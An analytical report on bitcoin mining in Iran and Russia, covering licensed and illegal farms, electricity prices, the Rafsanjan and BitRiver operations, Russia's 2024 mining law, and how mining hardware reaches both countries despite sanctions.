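On 4 October 2020 the cabinet ruled that licensed miners could exchange their coins only to pay for imports, according to Mehr News' *دولت مصوبه تعیین تکلیف تجهیزات استخراج رمز ارز را اصلاح کرد*. Miners must supply newly mined coins directly to channels that the central bank names. The energy ministry calculates a limit on the coins each site can supply, based on the electricity the site has used, and reports it to the bank. The limit is probably meant to stop licensed miners from passing off coins from unlicensed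 machines as legal ones.

The central bank later allowed licensed banks and moneychangers to pay for imports with these coins, as Bitcoin Magazine's *Iran Authorizes Use Of Officially Mined Cryptocurrency For Import Payments* reports. Broader rules followed in August 2022, covering import payments and miners' fuel and electricity supply, according to Central Banking's *Iran legalises crypto for imports*.

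The duty to sell can act as a second tax, which unlicensed miners avoid. According to Bitcoin Magazine, the 2019 rules required miners to sell their foreign currency through a central bank system at a rate below the open market's. Lob also expected the later requirement to sell to the central bank to reduce miners' profit margins.

It also limits how much the state can collect. Licensed sites were drawing 209 MW in May 2021. If they had run all year at 19 cents per kilowatt-hour, they would have earned about $350 million, a little over a third of Elliptic's estimate for the whole country. That is within the $200 million to $700 million a year that Hadi had projected for the industry. But the sites did not run all year, and the $10 million import order of August 2022 was far smaller than any of these amounts.

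### Where the licensed sites are

*Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts* (Sykes, 2021) takes the 209 MW figure from a Tavanir statement reported by the semi-official Tasnim agency. Tavanir counted 50 licensed centers in 14 of Iran's 31 provinces, an average of 4.2 MW each. Four months earlier, the energy ministry had counted 24 licensed farms and 310 MW, according to CoinDesk. The lower figure probably doesn't reflect a real decline, because Rajabi Mashhadi described the 310 MW as grid connections provided to miners, and a site can use less than its connection allows.

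Few of the 50 sites have a public name or address. CoinDesk mentions a Turkish company, iMiner, that reportedly received a licence for 6,000 machines in the city of Semnan, and a Ukrainian company, BeeMiner, that ran a 2 MW site at an undisclosed location. BeeMiner's chief executive said that getting a licence took two and a half months and some connections. Middle East Eye's *Iran* reports that a deputy communications minister confirmed a Chinese farm in the Aras free zone in the northwest, but that the zone's electricity officials denied it existed. The head of an association of mining farms told Middle East Eye that 90% of Iran's miners worked in free and special zones. This agrees with Hadi's figure of 13 licences out of 14, but is very unlikely to hold for unlicensed miners.

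Sykes puts the unlicensed share at 85%. With 209 MW of licensed mining, that implies a total of nearly 1,400 MW, more than twice the 600 MW that the state power company gave in January. IranWire, a news site run by Iranian journalists abroad, put the unlicensed share at around half, which implies a total of about 420 MW. Nobody had metered the unlicensed part, so the licensed figure is much more reliable than either total.

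### The Rafsanjan farm

Iran's best-known mine is in a special economic zone at Rafsanjan, in the southeastern province of Kerman. Iran International's *Bitcoin Mining In Iran Profitable Only For Chinese, Says Insider* reports that an adviser to President Hassan Rouhani opened it in 2019 as a "data center" and that the local governor called it the biggest in the Middle East. CoinDesk found that the operator, the Iran and China Investment Development Group, described a joint data center on its website and did not mention mining. Alavi told CoinDesk that the Chinese investors had come for cheap electricity and had started building on the industrial tariff. About a year later the government introduced the mining tariff, which raised their bills.

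In January 2021, during a wave of winter blackouts, a video of thousands of machines at the site spread online. Tavanir announced on 13 January that the farm had shut down. Its deputy head for distribution, Gholamali Rakhshani-Mehr, said in Mehr News' *مراکز استخراج رمز ارز کرمان و رفسنجان خاموش شد* that the farm had a licence and had gone offline because of high demand, as part of an effort to spare households power cuts. The governor of Rafsanjan said that the company had stopped voluntarily, but IranWire reports that the governor of Kerman ordered the closure after local protests. The company denied causing the blackouts and blamed an inefficient power industry.

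The company had a point. Even at 175 MW, the highest figure reported, the farm would have used about 0.4% of national demand, which had reached 41,000 MW at peak hours according to Yeni Safak's *Iranian Chinese bitcoin farm shut amid power outages*. The Fars news agency put the share at 4%, about ten times too high.

In April 2021, Hossein Jalali, Rafsanjan's member of parliament, said that the farm would reopen and that the Chinese money invested in it "should not be lost". IranWire reports that residents worried about new blackouts because nobody had improved the province's power supply since January.

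#### How much power it used

The 175 MW figure appeared in state media and in statements by the Blockchain Association, and the website of RHY, a Chinese mining company, has a video titled "175 MW Mine". But Rajabi Mashhadi said in Mehr News' *استخراج ارزرمز شرکت چینی- ایرانی در کرمان مجاز است* that a Chinese-Iranian mining company in Kerman, evidently the same one, had requested about 120 MW. CoinDesk reports that an electricity bill translated by The Diplomat showed an average of just under 60 MW over one month, and that BBC Persian reported a similar capacity.

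The bill is the best evidence because it records what the company actually used. All three figures could be right if 175 MW was the planned size, 120 MW the connection requested and 60 MW the actual draw. Middle East Eye reports 54,000 machines at the farm. At 175 MW, each would draw 3.2 kW, which is normal for a new machine of the time. At 60 MW, each would draw only 1.1 kW, less than even an old Antminer S9, so many of the machines must have been off or not yet installed. An Iranian reporter's count of 10,000 machines fits neither figure, since even at 60 MW each would draw 6 kW, nearly twice what a new machine would draw.

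Tavanir's national total also suggests that Rafsanjan was not drawing 175 MW in May 2021. If it had been, the other 49 licensed sites would have shared the remaining 34 MW, or about 0.7 MW each. BeeMiner's site was three times that size, and iMiner's 6,000 machines would have needed at least 8 MW. Sites of a few hundred kilowatts were legal, so such a low average was possible, but Rafsanjan was more likely using far less than 175 MW, or was still closed. If it was using 60 MW, the others would have averaged 3 MW.

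The evidence for a single Iranian mine above 100 MW consists of a plan, a power request and a company's video. Rafsanjan is evidence that Iran has run a 60 MW computing site, but not a larger one.

#### Who owned it

The operator's chairman, Mohammad Hassan Ranjbar, confirmed in a letter that the company ran the farm. Ranjbar argued that sanctions had left China as the only country able to invest in Iran. The Chinese partner's identity is less certain. Alavi, the Iranian bitcoin advocate Ziya Sadr and two anonymous miners all told CoinDesk that it was RHY. RHY's video supports their account, because it shows a car with a Persian number plate, but RHY did not answer CoinDesk's questions.

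Massoud Nouri, a reporter for Iranian state media, alleged that the Chinese were working with an unnamed "military organization". Sinaiee takes this to mean the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that protects Iran's political system and controls many businesses. Basij News, an outlet of the Guards' volunteer militia, linked the farm to privileges that Rouhani's government gave to insiders. The two allegations implicate rival political camps, each of which had a reason to blame the other during the blackouts. Neither Nouri nor Basij News supported the allegation with a contract or a share register.

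Nouri also said the farm paid less for power than Iranian miners did. Ranjbar's letter gives a price of 4,000 rials (400 toman) per kilowatt-hour. That is 17% below the standard winter rate for licensed miners, a difference that discounts available to any licensed miner could explain. If the letter is accurate, the farm was paying over five times the ordinary price when it closed.

### Do the Revolutionary Guards mine?

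The strongest documents on the Guards concern their electricity supply. According to IranWire, the 2025 budget bill exempted all Guard bases and headquarters, many militia centers, and mosques from paying for power. A mining machine at any of these places costs almost nothing to run, so even hardware that is unprofitable elsewhere would make money there. The exemption gives the Guards an opportunity and a motive to mine, but does not show that they do.

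In mid-2026 the United States sanctioned Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and accused it of helping to process hundreds of millions of dollars for the central bank and the Guards, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). The US Treasury and Israel had earlier acted against bitcoin wallets that they linked to the Guards. The Times of Israel's *Amid rolling blackouts in Iran, some blame power-intensive cryptocurrency mining* treats the action against the wallets as a sign that the Guards may be mining. This is weak evidence, because a wallet's owner can also buy coins or accept them as payment for oil. Tracing the coins back to payouts from a mining pool would be much better evidence.

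Iranian officials have admitted that some public and religious buildings host mines. In 2019 a deputy energy minister said that miners were operating in schools and mosques that received free electricity, according to CoinDesk. The same year a member of parliament, Fatemeh Zolqadr, said that two state television studios had been involved in mining. President Rouhani's chief of staff replied that the government had no mining farms but did not address the claim about state television, which answers to Iran's Supreme Leader rather than the president.

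More recent statements are vaguer. According to Sinaiee, reporters asked the energy minister, Abbas Aliabadi, in December 2024 whether particular businesses were organising illegal mining. He said that the authorities had found both large organised operations and household ones, but named nobody. IRIB News' *افزایش مجازات استفاده از ماینرهای غیرمجاز* reports that Sefidmou of Tavanir said some people mine openly, without muffling the noise, because they do not fear the law. These people could be well connected, or they could simply expect low fines. Sefidmou also said that inspectors need a court order to enter any premises, so they are unlikely to get into a Guard base.

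CoinDesk reported that a co-founder of Lubian, a Chinese mining pool that built a farm in Iran, boasted in 2020 of good relations with the energy and foreign ministries and "even the army". Chinese miners had their own reasons to advertise official contacts, but the boast suggests that foreign miners found military contacts useful. It does not show that the army owned any mines, and Iran's regular army is separate from the Guards.

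The broadest allegation is that the Guards run most of Iran's illegal mining. IranWire quotes an unnamed activist who argues that ordinary people and private companies could not get enough electricity for the country's hundreds of thousands of machines. But the machines don't have to be in the same place. IranWire's figures of 2,000 MW and 700,000 machines work out to an average of 2.9 kW per machine, about as much as an electric oven uses. The head of a licensed mining company told The Times of Israel that miners spread their machines across several rented apartments to avoid detection.

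The Guards control a wide network of religious schools, mosques and other bodies with free electricity. The Iranian journalist Ehsan Norouzi told CoinDesk that there will be a market for free power, but accepted that there is no proof that all of these bodies mine. It seems very likely that some of them have hosted mining machines, given officials' admissions about mosques and schools. It is not known how much of Iran's mining they account for, or whether Guard commanders organise it or local staff do it for themselves.

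## Where Russia's mines are and who supplies their power

Russia's biggest mines developed beside Siberian dams that had surplus electricity. Smaller miners came to the same area for its household electricity tariff, the lowest in the country. *Mining Bitcoin may soon be banned in Russia* (Pismennaya and Biryukov, 2022) places the largest mines in Siberia and the far north, and names BitRiver, Minespot and BitCluster among the biggest companies.

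### Why miners went to Irkutsk

The Irkutsk region lies west and north of Lake Baikal. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a hydroelectric dam at Bratsk, in the north of the region, and an aluminium smelter beside it to use the power. The smelter is the largest in the world, according to Fedorinova and Atkinson in *Russia’s largest bitcoin mine turns water into cash*. The dam and the smelter now belong to the energy and metals company En+ and its subsidiary Rusal. En+ had more hydropower than it could sell and wanted a wider range of customers, and cryptocurrency mines could use the surplus around the clock.

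BitRiver rented a building near the smelter. An old industrial district usually already has high-voltage lines and transformers, which can take much longer to get than a building. In neighbouring Buryatia, BitRiver finished a new 100 MW data center in spring 2025, but the grid company said it would not connect the site until 2030, according to 76.ru's *Битка не будет* (2026). The climate is also cold enough for outside air to cool the machines for most of the year.

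Irkutsk has the cheapest retail electricity in Russia (Quinn, 2021, *Bitcoin Miners Fleeing China Could Overload Siberia's Power Grid*). In 2023 city households there paid 1.42 rubles per kilowatt-hour, or about 1.7 cents, and rural households paid 0.98 rubles. Regulation keeps household prices low across the country. Russia's Supreme Court (2025) described the system as price discrimination, in which other customers pay more so that households can pay less. Data centers are among those other customers, and in early 2022 a co-founder of BitCluster said they paid around three times the household price (CoinDesk, 2022, *Electricity Consumption in Siberian Region Rises Fourfold Due to Crypto Mining*). Someone mining in a garage could therefore pay less per kilowatt-hour than a company with its own substation.

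Russian mines differ enormously in size and in where they get their power:

| Kind of site | Size | Power source |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial hosting site | Up to about 100 MW (BitRiver at Bratsk) | Surplus hydropower, or the grid at business prices |
| Household mine | A few kilowatts (the legal limit averages 8 kW) | The grid at the household tariff |
| Oil-field mine | About 0.2 MW in Gazprom Neft's pilot | Gas from the oil wells, burned in a generator on site |

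### BitRiver's hosting business

Igor Runets founded BitRiver in 2017. The company mainly hosted machines owned by its customers, providing the space, power and maintenance. Fedorinova and Atkinson report that its customers came from countries including the United States, Japan and China, and that hosting kept the company within the law when Russian law did not recognise mining. En+ supplied the Bratsk site with up to 100 MW, enough for about 30,000 machines of the kind on sale in 2020, which drew about 3.25 kW each.

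En+ then entered mining itself through Bit+, a joint venture with BitRiver. En+ Group (2020) announced that Bit+ already had 10 MW running at Bratsk and planned for about 40 MW. The machines sat in 14 converted shipping containers, each with room for 400. If full, the containers would have drawn 18 MW, so at 10 MW they must have been only a little over half full.

By mid-2022 BitRiver had five data centers totaling around 300 MW, according to DatacenterDynamics. The United States had sanctioned the company that April, but it kept growing. The Insider's *В России требуют объявить банкротом основателя крупнейшей майнинговой компании BitRiver* reports that in 2024 BitRiver managed 15 data centers with 533 MW and more than 175,000 machines. That is about 3 kW per machine, which is normal for fairly modern hardware.

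The System Operator, which manages Russia's national grid, estimated that mines and data centers had about 3 GW of connections in 2024, according to News.ru's *Майнеры и дата-центры в России резко нарастили аппетит к электричеству*. BitRiver's 533 MW would be 18% of that. Researchers at Moscow's Higher School of Economics told Kommersant, for *Майнинг бит*, that BitRiver had held more than half of the mining market. They can't have meant half of miners' total electricity use, but BitRiver may have had half of the hosting business.

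Another Bratsk mine may have had political help. The Moscow Times' *Irkutsk Bans Cryptocurrency Mining in Region’s South Until 2031* describes a Dossier Center investigation that linked member of parliament Andrey Lugovoi to a mining data center there that reportedly received discounted electricity at other customers' expense. The claim about other customers comes from a single source, and Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled businessman who opposes the government, funds the Dossier Center.

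### Household miners and the rush of 2021

After China banned mining in June 2021, some owners moved their machines to Siberia. In October the governor of Irkutsk, Igor Kobzev, wrote to the Russian government about an "avalanche" of underground mining and asked for higher electricity rates for miners. The head of a local energy company said seven Boeing 737s loaded with machines from China had landed in Irkutsk in the first half of January 2022. A 737 freighter carries roughly 20 tonnes and a boxed machine weighs about 16 kg, so the seven planes could have brought almost 9,000 machines, which together would draw 28 MW.

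The Cambridge map showed Russia's hashrate falling in those same months. The governor's letter and the flights make it more likely that the map was missing Russian miners than that they had switched off.

Estimates of how much electricity use grew in Irkutsk in 2021 vary wildly:

- Kobzev's letter put retail consumption 159% above the 2020 level, according to Quinn.
- Blockworks' *Proposed Russian Crypto Ban May Push Miners West* attributes almost the same figure, 158%, to the energy ministry.
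- The state news agency TASS reported a fourfold increase, according to CoinDesk.
- Analysts at a Russian energy research center put the increase at more than 50%, according to ForkLog's *Russia’s cryptocurrency mining energy consumption fell in 2022*.

A mistranslation could explain much of the difference. Russian officials often report growth by giving the new level as a percentage of the old one. If Kobzev did so, consumption in 2021 was 159% of the 2020 level, a rise of 59%, which agrees with the analysts. The fourfold figure is not believable for the whole region, because the Bratsk smelter alone uses a huge amount of power and did not quadruple its output. The figure may cover only a few neighbourhoods or one group of customers.

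A household that paid one cent per kilowatt-hour could run a 3.25 kW machine all year for about $285. At the data center price, the bill would have been about $850. A police official told TASS that people were putting machines in dog kennels.

### Mining with oil-field gas

Around the end of 2020, Gazprom Neft, the oil arm of the state-controlled gas company Gazprom, opened a cryptocurrency mining site at an oil field in Khanty-Mansiysk, in western Siberia. According to Neftegaz.RU, the site has its own power plant, which runs on gas that comes up with the oil. Companies often burn off, or flare, this gas when no pipeline is near enough to take it.

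JPT, an oil industry magazine, gives the results of the pilot. A mining company called Vekus brought a shipping container with 150 Antminer S9 machines, which used 49,500 cubic metres of gas in a month and mined 1.8 bitcoin. The gas figure is plausible. At 1,372 watts each, the machines would have drawn 206 kW and used 148,000 kWh in 30 days:

148,000 kWh ÷ 49,500 m³ ≈ 3 kWh per cubic metre

That is about 30% of the heat in the gas, which is normal for a small generator. The income is harder to explain, because at the size of the network in January 2021, 150 S9s would have earned only about 0.4 bitcoin in a month. Either the test took place well before the announcement, when there was less competition, or it used more hashrate than the published description suggests.

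Such a site needs no grid connection and pays no electricity tariff, but the flow of gas limits its size. With the same generators, a 100 MW mine would burn 800,000 cubic metres of gas a day. BitRiver agreed in June 2022 to build data centers on Gazprom Neft's flared gas, but Kommersant reports that the partners' sites closed when the contract ended.

Most newer gas projects are still plans. In September 2026 Gazprom proposed using the low-pressure gas left in its depleted Yamal fields to power data centers near the wells, according to ServerNews. Tsifrovye Moshchnosti wants to build a mining center of up to 25 MW, powered by gas engines, in the Yaroslavl region northeast of Moscow. The company's 2025 revenue was only 342,000 rubles (about $4,000), according to Kommersant, so most of the project's funding will have to come from outside.

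### The 2024 mining law

Russia's central bank proposed banning mining in January 2022, and the finance ministry opposed the idea five days later. The argument lasted until 8 August 2024, when President Vladimir Putin signed a law legalising mining, as TASS's *Putin signs law on legalizing cryptocurrency mining in Russia* reports. The detailed rules followed on 1 November, according to Interfax's *Russian government approves requirements for currency miners and mining infrastructure operators* (2024):

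- Companies and sole traders must join a register that the Federal Tax Service keeps. Operators of hosting sites have a separate register.
- Private individuals may mine without registering if they use no more than 6,000 kWh a month for it.
- Miners must tell the tax service how many coins they have mined and which address received them.
- The government can ban mining in a region for a set period if the region risks running short of electricity.

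Unlike Iran, Russia does not make registered miners sell their coins to the central bank. It taxes miners on the coins' market value on the day they receive them, minus mining costs, according to a tax service memo. The coins can still help Russia cope with sanctions. In December 2025 Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, described mining as in effect a hidden export and said cryptocurrency can pay for imports outside the usual channels, according to Vedomosti's *ФНС сообщила о легализации свыше 5500 майнеров* (2026).

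The individual limit averages 8.2 kW, enough to run two modern machines nonstop. The same decree made home mining more expensive by limiting how much electricity households can buy at the lower rates. The cheapest band now ends at 3,900 kWh a month or less, and the next at 6,000 kWh or less. These ceilings used to average about 10,200 and 16,000 kWh, according to Rambler's *В России резко выросло число криптоферм*. A household could once run four machines at the lowest rate, but now it can run one and have some power left at that rate for the house.

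These caps also affect people who do not mine. Vyacheslav Bezrukov, an electricity customer in Irkutsk, asked the Supreme Court to strike down the new bands, arguing that they had raised the cost of heating a house several times over. The court refused in June 2025, noting that regions can allow homes with electric heating up to 1.8 times as much during the heating season. Miners with electric heating also get the larger allowance, and a meter reading does not show whether the electricity went to a mining machine or a heater.

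### How many miners registered

The register listed 518 miners in February 2025, and the hosting register listed 91 operators, according to Mail.ru's *Более 600 майнеров и операторов инфраструктуры легализовали свою деятельность* (2025). A year later, more than 1,500 miners were registered, and the tax service counted another 4,000 individuals mining legally below the limit.

The register then began to shrink, with 375 miners leaving and 365 joining between January and September 2026. CNews's *Майнинг охладился* (2026) attributes these figures to the consulting firm Quattor Advisory. On 1 October the register had 1,473 members, of which 819 were sole traders and 654 were companies. The number of companies was still growing, but sole traders were leaving. The firm attributes the departures to low returns, ageing machines, power costs and possibly interruptions to internet service.

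Tax receipts suggest that much of the industry is undeclared. Miners owed 567 million rubles in tax for 2025, although the government had originally expected around 6 billion, according to RIA Novosti's *ФНС назвала сумму налогов, которую заплатят майнеры криптовалют за 2025 год* (2026). Profit tax made up 483 million of this, which at the 25% rate means that companies declared profits of about 1.9 billion rubles, or $23 million. With 15.5% of the world's hashrate, Russian miners would have produced around 25,000 bitcoin in the year, worth more than $2 billion. Electricity and hardware use up most of a miner's income, but a profit of only 1% is hard to believe. The tax service's explanations included low registration, the exchange rate, electricity tariffs and competition.

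In May 2026 the government decided to add miners' internet addresses to the registers, according to the news agency Prime. Grid operators can request data from the registers to check whether a large customer has registered.

### Where the farms are in 2026

The best recent regional figures come from MTS, a Russian telecoms company that sells software for finding unusual electricity use in smart-meter data. It detected more than 196,000 cases of mining in 2025, 44% more than the year before, according to CNews. The total counts detections rather than inspected sites, so it could include a farm twice if the farm moves, and might miss a registered mine with an ordinary power contract. Some of the growth may also come from more meters or better software, and MTS has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the software.

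Even so, the number is far above the few thousand legal miners. If each case involved one 3.25 kW machine, the machines would together draw about 640 MW, more than BitRiver had at its peak. If each involved two, they would draw nearly 1.3 GW.

Small-scale mining is also much less concentrated in Siberia than BitRiver was. Siberia had 18% of the cases in 2025, and the Irkutsk region had half of those, according to Infopro54's *Более 20% майнинговых ферм, выявленных в Сибири, нашли в Новосибирской области*. Irkutsk's share of the national total was therefore only about 9%, though this was the highest of any region.

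CNews reports that MTS recorded an 8% rise in the number of farms nationwide between 31 July and 30 September 2026. The number in Siberia rose by 18%, which brought its share of the total to 23%. The fastest growth, 63%, was in Krasnodar, a warm region on the Black Sea. The number also rose by 27% in Irkutsk, although the government had banned mining in the south of the region, and by 11% in Moscow, although a ban took effect there in mid-August. MTS did not publish these farms' power use, so a large percentage increase could still mean few megawatts. Electric heating may also account for part of the September increase in Siberia.

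### Why business miners are losing money

According to the mining company Promminer, cited in Blockport's *Higher power costs, strong ruble cut Russia’s Bitcoin mining rank*, grid electricity now costs Russian miners more than 5 rubles (about 6 cents) per kilowatt-hour, compared with a worldwide average for miners of 2.5 to 3 rubles. At 6 cents and the hashprice of late November 2026, a machine has to use less than 18 J/TH to cover its electricity. Many Russian miners have older machines that use more.

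An Irkutsk household can still make money with old hardware. Suppose its 2023 price of 1.42 rubles has since risen by half, to about 2.6 cents:

| | Business on the grid | Irkutsk household |
|---|---|---|
| Machine efficiency | 20 J/TH | 30 J/TH |
| Electricity price per kWh | 6 cents | 2.6 cents |
| Daily income per PH/s | $25.70 | $25.70 |
| Daily electricity cost per PH/s | $28.80 | $18.70 |
| Left over | –$3.10 | $7.00 |

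This difference may explain why the number of detected farms rose while the register shrank. Struggling businesses may have sold their old machines to households.

The exchange rate reduces miners' margins further because they earn in bitcoin, which trades in dollars, and pay for electricity in rubles. At 100 rubles to the dollar, roughly the rate at the end of 2024, $25.70 was worth 2,570 rubles. At 83 rubles it is worth about 2,130, which is 17% less, while the power bill stays the same. According to Quattor, the energy ministry has also published drafts that would raise miners' tariffs two- to fivefold. Even a doubling, to 12 cents, would make a new 15 J/TH machine unprofitable at the current hashprice.

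### How BitRiver collapsed

BitRiver's trouble started with its power supplier, En+. In December 2023 Fox, Runets' holding company, agreed to sell mining machines to an En+ subsidiary, Infrastruktura Sibiri. The subsidiary paid about $7.9 million in advance but never received the machines, according to Vedomosti's *Что известно о кризисе в майнинговой компании BitRiver* (2026). In April 2025 a court ordered Fox to repay the money. A source told Kommersant that BitRiver had won En+ tenders by bidding far below the market price.

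Runets says En+ cut off power to data centers in the north of the Irkutsk region in December 2024, causing heavy losses. BitRiver's sites in the region have since stopped working. Kommersant attributes this partly to the regional mining ban, but the ban does not cover Bratsk, so the dispute with En+ better explains the shutdown there.

Fox had pledged 13,544 machines at Bratsk and Ust-Ilimsk to Infrastruktura Sibiri as security. Bailiffs seized 6,031 of them in 2025, and 76.ru reports that nobody knows where the other 7,513 are. They would draw more than 20 MW if they were running elsewhere.

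BitRiver also had problems outside Irkutsk. Police and security officers helped close a 40 MW site in Ingushetia, in the North Caucasus, that had kept running despite a ban. In Norilsk, a power company won a judgment for 168.7 million rubles in unpaid bills. BitRiver had put 1.4 billion rubles into the Buryatia data center by early 2024, but when the building was ready it had no grid connection and little prospect of a mining permit. BitRiver said it had refitted the site for AI, but the local company that owned it entered bankruptcy proceedings in June 2026, according to the Buryatia newspaper Nomer Odin.

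Tax inspectors questioned the several million rubles a month that one of BitRiver's customers, an ordinary manufacturer, had been paying it for "computing services". Ignat Likhunov, a lawyer who took part in the inquiry as a technical expert, told Vedomosti that the payments were really for mining. When inspectors asked BitRiver what it had done for the money, it replied that it had carried out some computations on unspecified equipment. Likhunov said other customers had used the same arrangement.

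Police detained Runets at the end of January 2026 on charges of hiding money from the tax authorities. Prosecutors later added a fraud charge over the undelivered machines, and he has been in jail since July. A court declared Fox bankrupt in May. In November the bank PSB asked a court to declare Runets personally bankrupt over his guarantee of a 773 million ruble loan to the Buryatia company, according to Kommersant's *ПСБ подал заявление о банкротстве основателя BitRiver Игоря Рунца*.

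Russian mining did not shrink in 2025, although sites were closing at BitRiver, its largest hosting company. The System Operator's estimate of the connected capacity of mines and data centers rose from 3 GW to 4 GW that year, so other operators had evidently found both machines and power.

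## How mining machines reach sanctioned countries

Almost all the mining machines in Iran and Russia come from China. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, three Chinese manufacturers, Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, have more than 99% of the world market, and Bitmain alone has 82%. Bitmain makes the Antminer series and MicroBT makes the Whatsminer.

China's government could therefore cut off the supply of new machines to both countries with a single export ban, but it has not done so. China has not adopted the American and European sanctions on Russia, and Chinese companies have taken machines to Iran as well. The manufacturers also want American customers, which gives the United States some influence over them. It also gives them a reason to be discreet about Russian sales, though they have not stopped selling to Russia. MicroBT has opened a factory in Pennsylvania, according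 to CoinDesk's *Amid Sanctions, Bitcoin Mining Machines Are ‘Flowing’ Into Russia, as Industry Thrives* (2023).

### What customs records show

Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues (2026), economists at the International Monetary Fund, used Chinese customs records of exports by product and destination to follow mining machines from January 2018 to August 2023. In *What Drives Crypto Mining*, they identified two product codes that cover mining machines, partly by consulting Bitmain's website. Because the codes also cover other computers, they looked for sudden jumps in imports rather than relying on the totals. About 32% of mainland China's exports under these codes went to Hong Kong. The researchers assumed that Hong Kong was only a stop on the way and counted its re-exports instead.

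Between 2019 and 2021, Russia was among the 30 countries where imports of mining hardware rose most relative to the size of the economy. The Cambridge map showed Russia's hashrate falling in late 2021, but the customs data suggest that machines were arriving.

The records are less reliable about where machines end up. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are also on the list of 30, and both belong to a customs union with Russia, so a machine can travel on to Siberia without another customs declaration. Komaromi and colleagues tested whether trade inside customs unions distorted their results, but only for the European Union and the South American bloc Mercosur. Kazakhstan had a mining boom in 2021, so many of its imports probably stayed there at first. Didar Bekbau, founder of a Kazakh mining company, told CoinDesk that miners later left because of limits on their electricity, and that some may have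 gone to Russia.

Other trade data suggest that Russia gets most of its restricted technology directly from China. Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, compared Russian imports of such goods in the first halves of 2021 and 2023. Imports from Central Asia and the Caucasus had grown dramatically but still made up only a moderate share, and China was by far the largest supplier. China's share of all Russian imports rose from 25% to about 40% during 2022, according to BOFIT (2023), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. Most mining machines probably also come directly from China, since a Chinese seller doesn't need to hide a Russian destination from Chinese customs.

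Russia's import records have become less useful. The 2025 data leave out 180 categories of high-tech goods that earlier data included, according to *Covering their trail* by The Insider, an independent Russian outlet. The Insider thinks officials are trying to protect foreign suppliers from new sanctions.

### Getting machines into Iran

The bitcoin advocate Ziya Sadr told CoinDesk in January 2021 that for years Iran had no legal procedure for importing mining machines. Omid Alavi, the head of the mining services firm Vira Miner, told TRT World that the industry had grown using machines smuggled from China and other countries.

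Iran's special zones were the exception. A Chinese mining entrepreneur named He said a bonded zone, where goods can enter without clearing national customs, was the only place for legal, duty-free imports, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Mid-Size Chinese Cryptominers Weathering Risks to Access Cheap Power in Iran*. This helps explain why 13 of Iran's first 14 operating licences went to sites in free or special zones.

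When Iran began licensing mines, it made owners register their machines and pay any customs fees they had avoided. A machine at a licensed site may therefore have entered the country illegally.

Newly imported mining machines faced a 20% import tariff, or $400 to $600 on a machine worth $2,000 to $3,000, a typical price at the end of 2020. In early 2021 an unlicensed machine earned that much in four or five weeks, so the import tariff alone was a weak reason to smuggle. Avoiding registration was probably a stronger reason, because owners had to declare details that would help the power company charge them the electricity tariff for mining.

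#### Partners who bring their own machines

Many of the machines in Iran belonged to foreign companies and were never sold to Iranians. The co-founder of the Chinese mining pool Lubian said his company had its own customs clearance channels in Iran because it had experience in logistics. BeeMiner, the Ukrainian company with a 2 MW site, told CoinDesk that Chinese firms had asked it to host their machines. BeeMiner planned to expand to 70 MW, enough for about 21,000 modern machines, but there is no sign that it did.

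In these arrangements, a foreign miner ships machines it already owns, and the Iranian partner provides the building and the electricity. This avoids one of the main problems sanctions create, because no Iranian bank has to send money to a manufacturer. But the foreign owner can receive the bitcoin directly, so Iran may get little more than a fee for its power.

The owner also risks losing the machines. Crowdfund Insider reports that a miner named Liu ran a mine of 3,000 machines in a steel plant until neighbours complained about the noise and the authorities confiscated it. He seems to be Liu Feng, the Chinese miner who moved that many machines to Iran.

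#### Why old machines are worth sending

In January 2021 Iranian authorities said they had seized 45,000 machines that had been using 95 MW, an average of 2.1 kW each, according to TRT World. An old Antminer S9 draws 1.4 kW and a typical new machine of the time drew about 3.25 kW, so a mix of roughly 60% S9s and 40% new machines would produce that average. The 95 MW is probably an estimate, but it suggests that unlicensed miners were using a lot of old hardware.

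An S9 can still earn more than its electricity costs in Iran. At 98 J/TH and the hashprice of late November 2026, it breaks even at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than a quarter of what the median firm in the Cambridge survey paid. At Iran's ordinary 2020 price of 0.3 cents, it would earn about $90 a year after electricity. That isn't much, but the machine costs very little because hardly anyone outside countries with very cheap power still wants it.

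Used mining machines are plentiful. The Cambridge survey projected that miners worldwide would retire 61.8 EH/s of hardware by the end of 2024, and that about 87% of it would be reused or recycled. That is three to six times as much hashrate as Iran probably had before the 2026 war. Some of it would have been scrapped, but a fraction of one year's retired machines could have supplied all of Iran's mining. Sanctions on manufacturers would do little to stop this trade, because the sellers are thousands of other miners.

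### Getting machines into Russia

Russian companies were importing mining machines in bulk well before 2022. In 2019 the Federal Customs Service was investigating an importer, the Far-East Trading and Industrial Company, over 6,012 Bitmain machines it had brought in between August 2017 and February 2018. The imports themselves were not in dispute, but investigators suspected that the company had underpaid customs fees by about $1.2 million, or $200 a machine, according to CoinDesk's *Importer of Bitmain's Bitcoin Miners Draws Criminal Investigation in Russia* (2019).

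A much larger shipment reached BitRiver's site at Bratsk in December 2020. The 20,000 machines were worth $40 million to $60 million and had a total power of 70 MW, according to CoinDesk's *Mystery Entity Just Set up 20K Bitcoin Miners in Siberia* (2021). That is 3.5 kW each, so they were modern machines. CoinDesk reported that Runets, BitRiver's founder, said they had come from Asia but did not name the buyer or the seller.

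Then China banned mining in June 2021, and Chinese owners had to move their machines elsewhere. Planeloads landed in Irkutsk, and the second-hand market also grew quickly. On Avito, a Russian classified-ads site, interest in mining machines rose 14-fold over the year and supply 13-fold, according to ForkLog's *Russian demand for mining equipment grows fourteenfold*. Adverts are a poor measure of imports, because one machine can be resold several times. But supply could hardly have kept pace with demand unless new stock was arriving.

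Russia's customs service later banned exports of mining equipment until at least the end of 2025, according to ForkLog's *Mongolian Citizen Caught Smuggling Mining Equipment from Russia*. Officers at the Mongolian border enforced the ban against a woman traveling by taxi with two used Whatsminers. She said she was carrying them for a stranger in return for 400 rubles (about $5).

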